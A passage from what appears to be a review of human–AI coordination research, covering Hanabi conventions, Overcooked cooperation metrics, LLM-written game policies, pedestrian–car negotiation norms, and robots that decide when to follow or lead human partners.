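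The gap also doesn't measure how well an agent plays. One of the programs in the human–AI games had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays and failed 15% of the time, while two programs that were more cautious had no gap and almost never failed. A large gap doesn't prove that a team needs a convention, either. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents often played it a turn later and lost only 2.0 points per game. They lost 5.8 points when they were forbidden to play any card known only by its colour.

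The human figures come from a community that teaches its conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller for casual players. Even pairs who were nearly strangers scored 22.1 points, apparently because they had already learned the same system.

### Rare conventions that clones lose

Fukushima and Puphal also used the gap to check what cloning preserves. They trained a clone on 1,700 of the released human games and measured its plays with a level-5 partner.

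| Situation | People's gap | Clone's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any card, right after a colour hint to a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| Newest card, when it has had no hint | 48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone learned the common response to a colour hint about as well as level 5 had, but in the second situation, 95.5% of its plays failed. It had learned to play unhinted cards, but not when people do so. This may be partly because its partner, level 5, doesn't give the hints that would justify such plays. But the partner is not the whole explanation, because a clone of level 5, trained on the same amount of data and tested with the same partner, had a gap of 2.6 in that situation.

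These situations are rare in the released games, and the clones of level 5 became more faithful as their training data grew. The challenge's own proxies learned from far more games and had further training, but nobody has tested them this way. If they have lost the finesse, an agent that doesn't understand it won't lose points on the leaderboard but may well fail with the people the proxies stand in for. Dizdarević and colleagues' checks would probably miss this, because such rare plays hardly affect an average over all moves.

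### Scores and preferences

Testing agents with people avoids the problem of a faulty stand-in, but the result still depends on what researchers measure. Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The participants did not know which agent was which. Scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people preferred SmartBot on all seven questions, on topics such as trust, understanding and reliability.

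Experienced players were the most critical of Other-Play, while experts and novices gave SmartBot similar ratings. One experienced player scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. After Other-Play ignored several hints, another participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The study is too small to show that the two agents score equally well, but it shows that people can dislike a partner they do well with.

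*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a larger study by Siu, Peña and colleagues, found partly different results. In it, 241 people each played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a pool of eight. Off-belief learning agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't dislike agents just because they are learned. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time.

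The researchers then looked for measurements that predict how people rate an agent's teamwork. The results below exclude an agent that moved at random, because its very low scores and ratings would inflate the correlations.

| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.20 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.17 |
| Score with other runs of the same method | 0.23 |
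| Score with unrelated programs | 0.05 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings, even though participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score. Other-Play and a related method, Any-Play, scored best with unrelated programs but received low ratings.

Visible blunders seem to matter more than their effect on the score. Participants could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43% concerned a card the agent should have known was unplayable. Siu, Peña and colleagues also estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often lowers the rating by 9 points out of 35. That estimate relies on extrapolation, because apart from the random agent, none of the agents they tested with people did this in more than about 0.5% of moves.

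Ratings from different studies are hard to compare when each study uses its own questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two standard questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on whether the pair feels like a team. The data come from 409 people in three studies, including 94 who played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Ratings from standard questionnaires can still mislead, because a person may feel well supported by a partner who contributes little.

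### Who does the work, and who adapts

In Overcooked, a good score doesn't prove that the players cooperated, because one cook can often do everything. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how often one player's action makes the other's possible. For example, when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, the handover counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a finished soup and doesn't go back to the first cook.

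The study tested four agents with 31 people, after a pilot with five other people. HSP is Yu and colleagues' method with hidden rewards, and COLE is another method that trains an agent with a population of partners. Cooperation is optional in the Counter Circuit kitchen and required in the Forced Coordination kitchen. The last column for each kitchen gives the share of handovers the person offered that the agent did not accept.

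| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Constructive handovers | Not taken up | Forced Coordination: reward | Constructive handovers | Not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Reward and constructive handovers correlated strongly in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The strong correlation is largely due to Forced Coordination's floor plan. Each soup is worth 20 points and needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, so every 20 points takes four handovers. The averages in the table fit that ratio closely. The Counter Circuit result is more informative. COLE and its human partners served almost four soups per game with about two constructive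 handovers, so the cooks mostly worked separately.

Working separately isn't necessarily a fault, and the program counts any object left within the partner's reach as an offer, even if the person only wanted to free their hands. Another test removes that doubt by using a scripted partner that kept passing onions across the counter and left the cooking to the agent. The four agents failed to take up 76% to 100% of the handovers, and two of them never served a soup.

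In preliminary experiments, Biswas, Palod and colleagues rewarded agents for constructive handovers during training. The agents made more of them, but their scores stayed about the same, so a designer would still need to check that people wanted the extra handovers.

None of these measurements shows which partner adapted. In Siu and colleagues' first study, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, probably because the participants were learning. The convention gap can grow when either partner learns the other's habits. Fukushima and colleagues propose experiments that swap partners partway through. If people carried an agent's habits into their next game with another person, that would be evidence that the agent had changed their convention and not just followed it.

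## Following written conventions and unwritten norms

Some groups write their conventions down, so a newcomer can read them instead of inferring them from play. For example, Dizdarević and colleagues collected games from Hanabi players who share a long document of strategies. A language model can read such a document but may apply the rules badly, and asking a large model to choose every move is slow and expensive. Chirra and colleagues avoid the delay and expense by having the model write a program that plays the game.

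### Writing a policy as code

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. Chirra and colleagues gave each coding agent a description of a game's rules, its rewards, and what each player could see and do. The agent wrote a policy as code, ran games in which the policy played with itself, and revised the code based on the results. It had up to two hours, with no access to the internet or the game's source code, and had to record the reason for each revision. The finished policy then played the test games without the model, using only its own player's observations and memory.

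The agent had to produce a policy that would score well with partners from independent runs. It had no such partners to practise with, so it had to judge which version would suit them best. The instructions warned that this might not be the version with the highest self-play score. One run of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tested its policy with alternative partners it wrote itself. Some of them misread the policy's signals, so it revised the policy to change signals when a partner seemed to misread them.

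*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* found that somewhat older models coordinated poorly. In one game, Alice can use a light to tell Bob whether a pet is a cat or a dog, or take the safe option of letting him see the pet. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any code would be arbitrary but still used "light on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog. When both players received the same short statement of general principles for coordination, they performed better and consistently chose the safe option.

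The models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* either chose moves one at a time or wrote a whole policy without testing it. To see how much testing helps, Chirra and colleagues ran three models in ten environments. Revised policies had higher average cross-play scores than their first versions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than policies written in a single pass in 25 of the 30. But better models also account for much of the progress. Even the policies that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single pass beat the strongest earlier learning method in nine of the ten environments.

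### Overcooked V2 and Yokai

Gessler and colleagues designed Overcooked V2 because the original kitchens mostly tested whether agents could handle unfamiliar situations. In the new version, the recipe changes at random and sometimes only one cook can see it. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The six standard kitchens come in three pairs:

- In the demonstration kitchens, the informed cook can put the first ingredient in the pot for the other to copy.
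- In the grounded kitchens, pressing a button shows the recipe to both cooks but costs 5 points.
- In the test-time kitchens, the cooks have to develop a signal during the game, and they learn from the result of each delivery whether they understood each other.

The table gives average cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method. For each kitchen, the "best earlier method" is the highest scorer among six that Chirra and colleagues list.

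| Kitchen | Plain self-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Some of the earlier methods hardly learned to cook. GAMMA, for example, scored less than 25 in every kitchen even when paired with a copy of itself. Plain self-play is the more informative comparison because it scored 145 to 195 with a copy of itself and failed only with new partners.

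The programs for the test-time kitchens are fixed code, but they can adapt to a partner. In one of Fable's policies, the informed cook signals the recipe by placing markers on particular counters. If the pot stays empty for 20 timesteps, or the partner starts with the wrong ingredient, the cook tries a different pattern, up to four times in a game. In another policy, the uninformed cook considers 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the behaviour carries no message, and updates the probability of each after deliveries. This resembles reasoning about types, except that a language model chose the types.

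In Yokai, a cooperative card game, players look at face-down cards, move them and leave hints, trying to bring all the cards of each colour together. In games with nine cards and perfect memory, Other-Play had the best cross-play score of the earlier methods, 4.8, while Astra scored 7.3 and Fable 7.0. When players could forget cards they had seen, the earlier methods scored close to zero. Fable scored 6.9 and Astra 6.5, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a small sample of 25 games.

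Programs written by different models also worked together, and pairs from Astra and Fable did best. Weaker models did much worse, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring only 8 and 4 in the two test-time kitchens. But more capable models are not always better partners. When the instructions asked only for a high self-play score, these models had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play because they were better at exploiting private conventions.

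### Had the models seen the tests before?

Language models' training data may include descriptions of these benchmarks, so Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six kitchens, draw them, and explain what made coordination difficult in each. Astra could not name any kitchen or explain any of the difficulties, yet its policies beat every earlier method. Both Claude models in this test named all six kitchens, but none of the four models drew one exactly.

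The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In cross-play there, Astra scored 66 and 77, and Fable scored 64 and 75. An ordinary self-play agent scored 90 and 80 with a copy of itself but only 31 and 36 in cross-play.

These checks make it unlikely that the models recalled solutions. However, models from different companies were probably trained on many of the same texts, so they may interpret signals similarly. Chirra and colleagues accept this and point out that people also draw on shared understanding when they coordinate with strangers. Researchers can use Hanabi to test whether the models interpret signals as people do, by pairing them with partners based on human play.

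### Hanabi with the players' own rules

Hanabi players often call hints "clues". H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* defines the chop as a player's oldest unclued card, which is normally the next one they discard. Players give a play clue to show a teammate that a card can be played, and a save clue to stop a teammate from discarding a card. Each clue is mainly about one card, called its focus, even if it applies to several.

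In one example, the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, the yellow stack 4 and the purple stack 2. Alice points out a single 4 in Bob's hand, and Bob takes it as a play clue. Taken literally, the clue allows the card to be any of the five colors, but under the convention it must be red, green or blue, because those are the only 4s that can be played immediately.

Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the text of the conventions for Level 1, the most basic level, and tested the resulting policies with two kinds of partner. One was the will-hanabi-bot, a program with hand-written rules for playing with people. Its rules allow for some poor play but assume that its partner follows the conventions. The others were the proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on human games.

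| Policy | With the rule-following bot: no text | With text | With human proxies: no text | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 5.19 | – | 19.70 | – |

The text raised the four models' average score with the bot from 11.7 to 19.2. Fable scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. Off-belief learning scored 23.76 when agents from different training runs played together, but those agents did not share the bot's conventions.

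The models already knew something about these conventions. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models about them without supplying the text, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for describing the rules but only 42% to 75% for applying them to examples. This prior knowledge may explain why Fable, even without the text, did much better with the bot than off-belief learning did. The text could make a weak model perform worse. Cross-play scores between GPT-5.6 Luna's policies fell from 13.2 to 0.9 with the text, presumably because the model couldn't turn the rules into working code.

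Some policies also learned the finesse from the text. The clone in Fukushima and Puphal's study had failed to reproduce this move. Suppose the red stack has reached 1, Carol holds the red 3, and Bob's newest card is the red 2. Alice gives Carol a clue that suggests she should play her 3. Bob can see that a red 2 has to come first. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, he should look for the 2 among his clued cards. If none fits, the move is a finesse, and he should play his unclued cards in order, starting with the newest.

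In three-player games, a simple finesse was possible on about 0.4% of turns. Without the text, Astra's policies almost never gave the clue and never completed the finesse. With it, they gave the clue in 43% of cases and completed the finesse in 32%, compared with 57% and 48% for the bot. An agent can learn a rule from one written sentence even if the rule applies so rarely that a large set of games contains few examples.

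### Written rules and actual practice

Reading the rules made little difference with the human proxies, where the average score rose from 17.6 to 17.7. Scores fell for Opus and Fable and rose for Sol and Astra. All four differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and only the drop for Opus approaches two standard errors. The results therefore don't show that reading the rules makes an agent worse with these partners, but the large benefit seen with the bot did not appear.

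One likely reason is that Level 1 is a small part of what experienced players use. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) describes learning the system as a member of the group. The system has 25 levels, and as players advance, they learn to depart from the rules when a position requires it. The group's strategy document warns against treating the conventions as laws. Strong players may also avoid an efficient clue that a teammate could misunderstand. On its website, the H-Group invites other groups to choose the conventions they like.

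An agent that expects a Level 1 partner can misread a clue from someone who follows a more advanced rule or deliberately bends a basic one. The bot never causes this problem because Chirra and colleagues set it to play at Level 1. A high score with the bot therefore shows that the policy implements the written rules, but not that it can interpret clues from everyone who has learned them.

Some of the policies allow for misunderstandings. One that Fable wrote without the text relies less on its interpretation of a partner's clues after a card it expected to fit turns out not to. After two such failures, it uses only the literal content of the clues. This could help with people who have read the same document but apply it differently.

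### Training a neural policy toward the code

Even with the text, none of the code policies averaged more than 22 points when paired with a copy of itself, while established learning methods scored over 24. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game implies about the hidden cards. A neural network with a memory can learn to do this over billions of moves, but it can't read a document directly.

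The hybrid method trains such a network by self-play while encouraging it to choose the action that the code would choose. It minimises

L_SP − λ E[log π(a_code | τ)],

where L_SP is the self-play loss, a_code is the code's action after the history τ, E is the average over situations the network reaches in its own games, and λ is 0.2. This has the same form as the human-regularised training that Cornelisse and Vinitsky used for driving, with the code as the anchor instead of a clone of human drivers.

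The hybrid based on Astra's code scored 24.28 with a copy of itself and 24.14 in cross-play between runs. It averaged 21.75 with the human proxies and 21.97 with the rule-following bot, more than the bot scores with itself. The same learning algorithm without the code scored 11.64 with the proxies and 4.41 with the bot, so the code strongly affected which conventions the network learned.

The result also changes the interpretation of the text's weak effect with the proxies. The Astra code behind the hybrid had scored 17.87 with the proxies, almost 4 points less than the hybrid, although both came from the same Level 1 rules. Much of the code's shortfall was therefore probably due to limited skill rather than a conflict between the rules and human practice.

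The hybrid's lead with the proxies is smaller when measured against older results, since off-belief learning scored 21.04 on the 2025 leaderboard but 19.70 in this study. In games with four or five players, the Astra hybrid scored slightly lower with the bot than the code alone did, averaging 20.0 compared with 20.9 in five-player games.

No people played with any of these policies. Chirra and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

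### Norms that nobody has written down

Pedestrians and drivers have traffic laws but no written guide to the brief negotiations over who goes first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied these negotiations in a simple computer game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Their paths cross, and they can only change speed. Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 points are gone. The first to cross gains 50. A collision replaces these scores with −150 for the pedestrian and −100 for the car. A pair's combined score can therefore range from −250 to 150.

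The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people, who did not know whether they were playing with a person or a program. They then tested five small, fast language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini. The models were too slow to play live, so each took over a recorded game for two seconds at a time while the other player's recorded movements continued. A network trained on the human games estimated the likely outcome.

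None of the models was both as safe and as assertive as people. Three made collisions more likely without improving their chances of crossing first. A fourth improved its chances but also made collisions more likely. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but too hesitant. Asking the models to first predict the other player's intentions made little difference. Asking them to fear collisions made them safer, but they crossed first less often.

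To find out what the models were missing, Yang and colleagues compared the people's most successful games with the rest. They identified three principles and a way to represent each.

**Predictable outcome.** In good games, it soon becomes clear who will go first. At each moment, a network estimates the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide. The uncertainty is the entropy

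h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 1.58 bits when all three outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The researchers add this up over time and use a total of 5.27 to separate the best games from the others. Players would reach that total after about 3.3 seconds of complete uncertainty, in a game that lasts 6.2 seconds on average.

**Complementary values.** One player should press ahead while the other yields. Yang and colleagues give each player an angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic):

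θ = arctan(r_other / r_self).

Here r_other rises exponentially with the other player's average speed so far. r_self rises the same way with the player's own average speed and with how far their current speed exceeds the human average. In a good game, the two angles add up to about 90°.

Despite its name, this measures speed. Multiplying the tangents of the two angles cancels the average speeds, so the angles add up to 90° exactly when one player is as far above the human average as the other is below it, after adjusting for the difference between cars and pedestrians. For two players who have covered equivalent distances, the sum is about 40° if both move one unit faster than average and about 140° if both move one unit slower. But the sum is also 90° when both players keep to the average speed, even if neither is yielding and they are about to collide.

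**Recognition of advantage.** The player with a better starting position or speed usually goes first. When neither has a head start, the car still tends to go first, probably because a collision harms it less. This principle has no formula. A model is instructed to speed up at the start if it has an advantage, and later to be more assertive as the car and more cautious as the pedestrian.

When the instructions included all three principles, three models made collisions less likely than people did while still going first about as often. The comparison isn't entirely even, because only these models received the calculated entropy and angles.

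The principle of recognizing advantage helped least in tests with recorded human movements, but it was essential when a policy played with a copy of itself. Two identical policies that ignore the difference between their positions may both rush ahead or both wait. The principle solves this just as a rule about who goes first does at a junction.

### The test with people

For live play, Yang and colleagues trained a small network to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash's decisions. Every half-second, the network uses the last second of movement to choose whether to speed up, slow down or continue, and to set a target speed. They trained four of these networks, each from a different set of instructions, and tested them with 24 new participants. Each person played 18 games with each network and believed some partners were human.

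The network based on the three principles and its partner together scored nearly four times as much as the network based on the plain instructions and its partner. Their total was also 43% above the average for pairs of people in the first experiment. However, those were different participants, and they were paid according to how they ranked against one another, which may have made them more competitive.

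The network based on fear of collisions also did well. The three principles beat it by only 12%, which implies that it scored about 28% more than pairs of people. Much of the improvement over people may therefore come from avoiding collisions, which lose a pair far more points than a perfect game earns.

Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination. In games between programs, networks that copied people scored lower than the network based on the principles. Copying only the best games worked worst, probably because those games contain no examples of recovering from a bad start. But the imitators did not play with people, and they were not compared with an agent that plays a best response to a human clone. In Overcooked and Hanabi, such agents had done much better than the clone.

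An agent trained by reinforcement learning to pursue only its own score did well at its partners' expense. Adding rewards based on the principles produced the highest total score of the ten programs. But the new reward also included the partner's score and a heavier penalty for collision risk, so the principles may not fully explain the result.

### Following human norms or improving on them

The agent follows people on who should go first, since its rules about head starts and cars describe what people usually did. It improves on them by acting more consistently and breaking deadlocks sooner. It is like a driver who always keeps right among people who keep right 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues say they wanted to approximate high-quality human play, not average play, so a score above the human average does not by itself show that the agent follows a different norm.

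The agent and its human partners both scored higher than people paired with each other, and the partners gained more. People in human pairs averaged about 41 points each, based on the individual scores that Yang and colleagues list. The agent scored 24% more than that, or about 51, and its partners averaged 68. The agent may often have let them go first, or it may have lost more points by changing speed.

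One of its rules, that the car should be more assertive because the pedestrian has more to lose in a collision, is still questionable outside the game. People give way to cars for this reason, so an agent can learn the pattern from them and then benefit from their fear. The recorded games show that people yield to cars, but they don't show whether people think cars should have priority. Eighteen short games per person also can't show whether pedestrians would become more cautious after months of meeting cars that drive as if pedestrians will yield.

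## When to follow a person and when to lead

An agent that always follows people leaves them with the convention they already have, even if it is a poor one. If another convention would serve the group better, the agent can keep using it until people switch, but the team fails to coordinate in the meantime.

### What insisting costs

Suppose a person and an agent work together for several rounds. They earn 6 points in a round if both follow the person's convention, 10 if both follow the agent's, and nothing if they don't match. If the agent insists on its own convention, the person switches to it for good with probability α after each mismatch. The chance that they still don't match in round t is (1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹, so insisting for all T rounds earns an average of

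10 × [T − (1 − (1 − α)ᵀ)/α].

| Rounds | α | Always following | Always insisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 60 | 62 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 60 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 30 | 19 |

The agent can do better by insisting for a while and then giving in. If it insists for one more round, it gives up 6 points now but has probability α of gaining 4 points in every later round. With n rounds left, including the current one, this is worthwhile if 4α(n − 1) > 6. When α is 0.25, at least eight rounds must remain. In a ten-round game, the agent should therefore insist for three rounds and then follow if the person hasn't switched, which earns 65 points on average. When α is 0.1, insisting is worthwhile only if at least 17 rounds remain.

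Mismatches can also reduce the person's trust in the agent. If each mismatch does c points of damage, insisting for another round is worthwhile only if 4α(n − 1) is more than 6 + c. With α = 0.25 and ten rounds, damage of 3 points per mismatch is enough to make the agent follow from the start. An agent that never gives in has 3.8 mismatches on average, so damage of only 0.6 points per mismatch is enough to eliminate its small lead over following.

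### A robot that insists until the person proves unwilling

In practice, an agent doesn't know α when it meets someone. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) considers a person and the robot HERB carrying a table out of a room. The robot does better facing the door, because its forward-facing sensor can then see the doorway. A person who doesn't know this may turn the table the other way.

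The bounded-memory adaptation model describes how a person may adapt to a robot during a shared task. A mode is a complete way of doing the task, such as turning the table until the robot faces the door. The person remembers only the last k steps and assumes the robot is following the mode it used most often in those steps. The person then switches to that mode with probability α, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. The model also includes a small chance that the person takes an unrelated action.

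The robot starts by treating five values of α as equally likely and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each value by α if the person switches and by 1 − α if the person refuses, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
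| After one refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |

In the ten-round game, a robot with these beliefs should insist twice and then give in. It would average 73 points over people with these five values of α, compared with 64 for always insisting and 60 for always following. Nikolaidis and colleagues use a planner that works out such a policy in advance and takes into account what the robot learns from a disagreement. In a task with several stages, the robot might test whether the person will adapt later by disagreeing at a stage where this does little harm, even if the person is already doing that stage in the best way.

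Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot online with 69 people, who pressed buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. If the person and the robot chose different directions, the table did not move. The starting position made the worse plan look quicker, and the researchers kept only participants who preferred that plan. Some worked with the adaptive robot and some with a robot that never switched to the person's plan. The rest did cross-training, in which they swapped roles with a robot so that it could learn their preference.

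By the end, 57% of people with the adaptive robot had switched to its better plan, compared with 26% of those who had cross-trained (p = .036). Everyone with the robot that never gave in switched, because they couldn't finish otherwise. But people rated that robot as less trustworthy than the adaptive one (p = .048), and a fifth of them made negative comments about its behavior. The trust result is fragile, since it rests on a single statement and only just reaches significance. People were not significantly more satisfied with the adaptive robot.

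The adaptive robot in this study assumed that people remember three steps. In a pilot with 30 people, it had assumed they remember only one, and in 23% of cases the pair kept swapping directions, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. This could start when the robot gave in just as the person switched to the robot's plan. They still didn't match, so the person went back to their original direction. The robot had used that direction one step earlier, so under the one-step model, the return counted as evidence that the person was willing to adapt, and the robot insisted on its plan again. With a three-step memory, the robot could tell that the person had gone back to their own earlier choice.

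### People learn that the robot gives in

Nikolaidis and colleagues predicted that a robot that gives in would earn people's trust and make them more willing to follow it later. They tested this by having 43 people carry the table with the adaptive robot in two rounds of trials, resetting the robot's estimate of each person between rounds. Trust rose among those who had refused to switch in the first round (p < .001), but only 13% of them switched in the second. The share of all participants who followed the robot's plan rose from 47% to 53%, which was not a significant change.

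A likely reason is that these people had succeeded by doing the task their own way and become more confident in it. In the first round, people were more likely to adapt if they trusted the robot more and if they were less confident in themselves. The robot's giving in seems to have raised both their trust in it and their self-confidence, which have opposite effects on whether people adapt.

In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79% refused again. Some said they had seen the robot change its plan and expected it to do so again. Only half of those who had adapted with the table did so in the hallway. Of the other half, 29% said they were already on the correct side, because people should walk on the right.

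So α varies with the task, existing conventions and what the robot has done before. If a robot always gives in after two mismatches, people may learn to hold out for two rounds, which makes the robot's insistence pointless.

### Giving in without having to

When two partners pull a table in opposite directions, nothing moves, so even a robot that pursues only the task eventually has to give in. A robot arm that a person directs with a joystick, however, can ignore the person. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues therefore penalize the arm for each step in which it appears to be heading for a different goal from the person's. The robot's preferred goal is worth 11 points and the other is worth 10, but the robot loses 0.32 points for each step of clear disagreement. Leading can gain only 1 point, so about three such steps cancel the gain.

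In the study, 51 people used the arm to clear two bottles from a table. With the adaptive arm, 9 of 16 people guided it to its preferred bottle in the last of three trials. With an arm that always followed, 15 of 17 kept to their own choice throughout. People trusted the adaptive arm more than one that always led (p = .010). Their trust in it did not differ significantly from trust in the arm that always followed, though a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

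The comparison with the arm that always led is flawed because the researchers told the other two groups beforehand that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, which may have made disagreement easier to accept. The researchers also assigned the arm whichever bottle the participant had not chosen, so the arm's preferred bottle had no real advantage. The study therefore shows that an arm can lead people without losing much of their trust, but not that following it made them better off.

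### Showing people a better option

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, describes how people sometimes learn what a robot can do and choose their own best response instead of copying its plan. For example, a robot reaching for a bottle may knock a bin off the table because it doesn't know where another bin is. A person who sees this will probably move a bin out of the way next time, but they still won't know that a second bottle is too heavy for the robot unless someone empties it first.

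Suppose the robot can choose an action that the person already knows how to support, which earns 6 points a round. Another action would earn 10 with the right support, but nothing until the person learns what to do. They learn this with probability α when the robot tries the action, soon enough to respond in the same round. With n rounds left, trying it once is worthwhile if

α × n × (10 − 6) > (1 − α) × 6.

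With α = 0.25, this requires at least five rounds, compared with eight in the earlier game, because a successful demonstration no longer wastes a round. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, once the robot has taught the person an action, it should keep using the best action the person has learned. Any demonstration should therefore come early, when the person has the most rounds left to use the lesson. In a table-clearing experiment with people, teams performed better with this approach than with policies that assumed people would adopt the robot's plan completely.

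A demonstration changes people's behaviour by giving them accurate information about the robot, even when the robot has to fail on purpose to provide it. Robots can also lead by intervening. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which either partner may choose badly. Its method for deciding when the robot should intervene improved both team performance and trust (p < .001 for each).

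### Cars that plan for drivers' reactions

On the road, an agent can influence someone within seconds, without changing their habits. Many self-driving cars treat other vehicles as moving obstacles and try to stay out of their way. According to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, this is physically safe but makes the cars defensive and hard for other drivers to interpret.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that takes drivers' reactions into account. They first estimate a reward function that explains how people drive, and assume that a driver will respond to the car in whatever way maximises that reward. The car then chooses its actions u to maximise

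R_car(u, h(u)),

where h(u) is the driver's predicted response to u. This has the same form as the steering problem J(A, R(A)). *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as a game with a leader and a follower, in which the car moves first.

The car's planning produced several manoeuvres that resemble signals, though nobody had programmed it with any. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. In a user study, the car seemed able to change people's driving in the ways it had planned.

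Insisting is riskier in traffic than with a table, because a refusal can mean a collision. Suppose merging in front of someone gains the car 3 points if they brake and loses it 1,000 points if they don't. The merge is worthwhile only if the probability of braking is above 1,000/1,003, or 99.7%. A car can't safely find out how willing a driver is to brake by repeatedly pulling out in front of them, so it needs an accurate model beforehand or a cautious test. The calculation leaves out the other driver's inconvenience unless the designer includes it in the car's reward. The other driver probably loses a little when the car cuts in, although they gain when it backs up at the junction.

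### When the choice is a matter of preference

In the table and bottle studies, the researchers decided which plan was better. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) studies a task in which the better choice depends on what the person values. The participant plays a soldier who searches buildings, and a robotic system recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds. Without it, the soldier loses 5 health points if there is a threat inside.

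Each person's reward is

−w × (health cost) − (1 − w) × (time cost),

where w measures how much they care about health. Suppose an injury has a health cost of 10, the delay has a time cost of 5, and the chance of a threat is 30%. For someone with w = 0.7, the expected cost of going in unprotected is 0.7 × 10 × 0.3 = 2.1, and the cost of waiting is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so they should wait. For someone with w = 0.5, the costs are 1.5 and 2.5, so they should go straight in.

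The system assumes that people accept its recommendation with a probability equal to their current trust, and otherwise tend to choose what suits their own values. Trust rises if the recommended action turns out at least as well for the person, by their own weights, as the alternative would have, and falls if it doesn't. A system whose values differ from the person's can therefore lose trust even if it estimates the danger perfectly.

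Bhat and colleagues tested three versions of the system in two experiments with 54 people in total. The first version assumed that the person shared its values. The second learned the person's values but used them only to predict the person's trust and choices. The third learned the person's values and adopted them. When the system started with a good estimate of those values, based on data from earlier participants, adopting them brought no clear benefit. When it started without that information, people trusted the third version more and thought the team did better, but the team's objective performance was the same. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) described the result as an improvement in team performance, although the paper found no objective improvement.

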